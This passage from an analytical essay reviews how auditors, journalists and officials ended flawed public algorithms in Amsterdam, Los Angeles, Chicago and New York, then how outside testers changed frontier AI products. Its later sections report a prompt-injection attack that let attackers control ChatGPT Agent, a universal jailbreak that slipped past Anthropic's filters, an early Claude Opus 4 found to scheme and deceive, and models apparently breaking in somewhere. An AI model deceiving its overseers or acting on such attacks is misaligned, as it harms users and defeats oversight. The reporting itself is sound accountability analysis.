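To correct the first version, the developers gave less weight in training to past cases where non-Western applicants' applications contained serious errors, and more weight to cases where Western applicants' applications contained similar errors. This worked on past cases, but the bias came back in the opposite direction in the pilot.

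The pilot ran from April to August 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications, each of which a caseworker also reviewed. The Pulitzer Center article reports that the model flagged more people than the old method and was no better at finding the right ones. The city's account, on openresearch.amsterdam, is more favorable. It describes fewer false alarms and apparently better performance, but reports that the test for bias was inconclusive.

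A pilot of this size could easily be inconclusive. Suppose the applicants were split evenly into 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 11.4% of the women. That is a gap of 1.4 percentage points, or 14% in relative terms. In groups this size, chance alone can produce a difference of up to about three percentage points, so the city could not have distinguished this gap from chance.

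In early November 2023 Hans de Zwart, a researcher who had advised the city on the project, recommended ending it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project later that month because the team could not be certain the model did not discriminate. The project manager had wanted about 12 more months of testing. Groot Wassink later told the council that other parties would rightly have criticized him for continuing. The council endorsed his decision in April 2024.

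Welfare recipients had less influence on the project than the city suggests when it calls their participation "crucial". In March 2022 their advisory council called for an end to the project, partly because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In response, the developers removed some variables from the model, including age, but continued the project for another 20 months.

Ending Smart Check also returned the work to caseworkers who, according to the city's own figures, wrongly suspected Dutch nationals and women more often than others. That finding may have been the most useful thing the city learned from the project, on which it had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. The city promised a report on the caseworkers' biases, then postponed it several times.

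### Police scores in Los Angeles and Chicago

The Los Angeles police used a cruder method in a programme called LASER, which began in 2011. Analysts gave people points, such as five for gang membership and one for each recent contact with the police. Officers received bulletins about the people with the most points and were expected to seek them out. If officers stopped someone with 15 points five times, that person would reach 20 without committing a crime and become a higher priority for the next stop.

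In 2018 the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition sued for records of the police department's LASER programme. The civilian commission that oversees the police asked its inspector general, Mark Smith, to review the programme. Smith had access to internal files and reported in March 2019 that police stations had been inconsistent in choosing people for the programme's list of "chronic offenders". Nearly half of the people on the list had at most one arrest for a violent crime. The department had suspended the list in August 2018 as pressure grew, and the police chief, Michel Moore, ended the rest of LASER in April 2019.

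Smith's review also covered PredPol, commercial software that predicted where crimes such as car theft would happen. He could not tell whether it worked, partly because the police data were unreliable. The department kept it for another year. When Moore dropped it in April 2020, he blamed the pandemic's effect on the budget. The inspector general had similar access to both programmes and the same chief could end either, so the difference in timing suggests that a specific, embarrassing finding matters a great deal. However, a list of named people is also easier to campaign against than a map, which could also explain the difference.

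Chicago's police took much longer to react to bad results. With researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology, they used arrest and crime records to rate people's risk of shooting someone or being shot. In 2016 researchers at RAND, a policy institute, reported that the 426 people on the 2013 pilot list had become victims of shootings about as often as similar people not on the list, but that police had arrested them for shootings more often. The department replied that it had since improved the model, and kept using scores for three more years. By 2017 it had rated almost 400,000 people.

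The department retired the programme in November 2019, while the city's inspector general was examining it. The inspector general's report, published the following January, described unreliable scores, poorly trained officers and a method that could count arrests against people whom no court had convicted. The report came too late to have ended the programme, though the inquiry may have contributed to the decision. The programme might have ended without the inquiry, because federal grants had paid for much of the work and the department had no long-term plan to maintain it.

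### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York's technology office launched the MyCity chatbot for business owners in 2023. Anyone could test it, and reporters did so in early 2024. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), it advised that employers could take a share of workers' tips, landlords could reject tenants with housing vouchers and shops could refuse cash. All three practices are illegal in New York.

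Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix the chatbot. The city kept the chatbot online, corrected some of its answers, and told users not to treat them as legal advice. Kevin Kim, the small-business commissioner whose office had worked on the tool, had earlier discussed a customer's lawsuit against an airline over its chatbot's mistake. "That can't happen to government," he said, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024). In March 2025 the city expanded the chatbot to cover government services in general.

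New York City's comptroller, an elected official who audits city agencies, published a review of the whole MyCity website on 30 December 2025. The comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes how the chatbot first said it had no information about business waste, then gave a detailed answer to the same question. Typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the response.

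The technology office said the chatbot was more than 95% accurate. The auditors replied that the office had excluded some questions, and that counting all of them gave weekly accuracy rates of 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. Users asked more than 2,200 questions that July and August. If the auditors' rates applied to both months, about 160 to 330 questions did not get an accurate answer.

The auditors also reported that 71% of users who rated an answer were unhappy with it. This figure is weaker than their other one because only 70 people left a rating, and annoyed users are probably more likely to leave one.

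The office rejected all seven of the audit's recommendations. One was to test the chatbot systematically for flaws. The office said it already did this and supplied a one-page summary of a 2023 test as evidence. Another was to consider whether to continue, change or end the wider MyCity project, which had cost more than $100 million.

The chatbot lasted only five more weeks. In late January 2026 Zohran Mamdani, who had become mayor at the start of the month, called it "functionally unusable" at a press conference on the city's $12 billion budget gap. By 4 February it was gone. His spokeswoman said that a member of his transition team had seen the press reports and suggested cutting the chatbot to save money. That makes the press reports a more likely cause than the audit, but the chatbot had stayed up for nearly two years after the first tests and was removed only after the mayor changed.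 The saving was about $500,000, or 0.004% of the gap, so the chatbot was probably more useful to Mamdani as an example of his predecessor's waste than as a budget cut.

In July, City & State asked officials whether they had found any other inappropriate uses of AI in city agencies. They did not reply.

### Access, findings and someone willing to act

| System | Who could examine it | Main finding | Who could stop it | What happened | Other possible causes |
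|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam's fraud model | Court of audit; later, journalists | Risk of bias; poorly organised responsibility | City executive | Stopped in 2021 or early 2022; successor abandoned | National scandal; city's own tests; earlier press reports |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | City's own team; outside adviser | Could not rule out discrimination | Alderman | Stopped in November 2023 | Fear of political criticism |
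| Los Angeles, LASER | Police inspector general | Inconsistent selection; many people with little record of violence | Police chief | List suspended in 2018; programme ended in 2019 | Campaign and lawsuit |
| Los Angeles, PredPol | Police inspector general | Effect on crime unclear | Police chief | Ended in 2020 | Pandemic budget |
| Chicago's risk list | RAND; city inspector general | Little sign that it predicted victims; unreliable scores | Police leadership | Retired in 2019 | Federal grants; no plan to maintain it |
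| New York's MyCity chatbot | Anyone, by asking questions; comptroller | Illegal and inconsistent advice | Mayor | Removed in February 2026 | New mayor; budget gap |

Someone had enough access in every case, although how much was enough depended on the system. Reporters needed only a web browser to show that the chatbot gave illegal advice, while the Rotterdam journalists needed the model itself. The findings that led to action fairly quickly were also simple enough for a politician to understand in one sentence.

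None of the auditors or inspectors could stop a system themselves. They depended on an official who could, and usually some official had held that power all along. Chicago's police could have dropped their list in 2016, and Adams could have removed the chatbot in 2024. The power to stop a system therefore explains who ended it better than it explains when. Officials seem to have acted once keeping the system became more awkward than dropping it.

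Auditors in Chicago and New York both found that police could confirm only a small share of alerts from ShotSpotter, a gunshot detector, as shootings. Chicago stopped using it in September 2024 under a mayor who had campaigned against it. New York, where the police still supported it, was using it in 2025. Both cities had access, a specific finding and officials who could end the contract, but only Chicago had a mayor who wanted to end it.

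These systems were also fairly easy to end because the cities had alternatives. Rotterdam could select people at random, Amsterdam still had its caseworkers, and New York could send business owners back to its website. A city that had dismissed the staff who used to do the work would find it much harder to stop using the software.

### The systems that nobody studied

These cases are a biased sample, because reporters and academics are drawn to systems that end in scandal and may overlook one that performs badly for years. We know so much about Rotterdam's model partly because, of the dozens of cities the journalists contacted, only Rotterdam was willing to share the code behind its algorithm. Sharing it made Rotterdam the best-known example of a biased welfare algorithm in Europe, which may discourage other cities from being as open.

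The Dutch register that records the end of Rotterdam's model also lists a municipal system that helps decide which welfare recipients' savings to investigate. Its entry, last changed in June 2024, lists the system as "in use", and the impact assessment field is blank. The system may be fair, but without a study like those in Rotterdam and Amsterdam, neither the residents nor the municipality can be confident that it is.

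The cases also omit successes that no one outside heard about, as would happen if an official read an auditor's email and quietly dropped a bad tool. They therefore show how oversight can end a system, but not how often it does.

### What outsiders changed at frontier developers

Outside testers have found flaws in frontier systems that the developers then fixed. The clearest examples come from the American and British government institutes, whose findings OpenAI and Anthropic described in September 2025.

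The American centre had tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser for its user. It found two security flaws that, combined with hidden instructions to the AI, let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI made further repairs as a result.

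Government testers found a way to disguise harmful requests so that Anthropic's filters missed them. The method was a universal jailbreak, meaning it worked across many kinds of dangerous requests. Anthropic said it redesigned part of its safeguards in response, because blocking only that method would have left similar ones open.

As in Los Angeles, people with unusual access made a specific finding. But the developers had a strong reason to cooperate, since criminals could have used the same flaws against their customers. The repairs were also much cheaper than withdrawing a product. The public accounts came mainly from the companies, which had little reason to publicize findings they had disputed or ignored.

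Evidence that outsiders changed a release is weaker. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against deploying it because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic trained the model further, released a later version that May, and published Apollo's advice. However, Anthropic had seen related problems in its own tests and was still developing the model, so it might have made the same changes without Apollo's advice.

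The best example of an official stopping a frontier product comes from privacy law. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, citing a recent data leak, the lack of age checks and doubts about the legal basis for training on personal information. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after adding an age check, clearer privacy notices and a form for Europeans to object to the use of their data. The regulator did not need access to the model to find these problems, but judging whether a model might help to build a biological weapon would require it.

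Public pressure can also produce a change that doesn't last. In January 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualized images of real women. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot, and regulators in Britain and California opened investigations. Within days the company announced restrictions on such images. If Council Speaker Julie Menin's account of her October test is right, the restrictions either had gaps or had weakened, and the regulators had not caught the problem.

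No developer appears to have said publicly that a disclosure law made it delay, change or cancel a release. The complaints about Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex both came after release, and neither complaint is known to have changed the model. Disclosure laws may still have effects that outsiders cannot see. A company might run an extra test because it will have to publish a summary, and would have no reason to announce that.

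### Steps the companies took themselves

Developers have also delayed or restricted models with no publicly known outside finding or order. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against biological and chemical weapons, although it had not established that the model needed them. That summer OpenAI twice postponed a model whose weights it planned to publish, the second time for more safety tests.

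These decisions probably made people safer, but the companies made them under their own policies and judgement, and no outsider could have required them, so they are not evidence that oversight works. They also don't show that the companies would act the same way if a delay meant losing a large customer or the lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's discovery of a fourth break-in by its models was partly a result of outside oversight. The company ran the search itself, and METR had no power to order one, but Anthropic noticed the gap in its first search only because an outsider was about to look.
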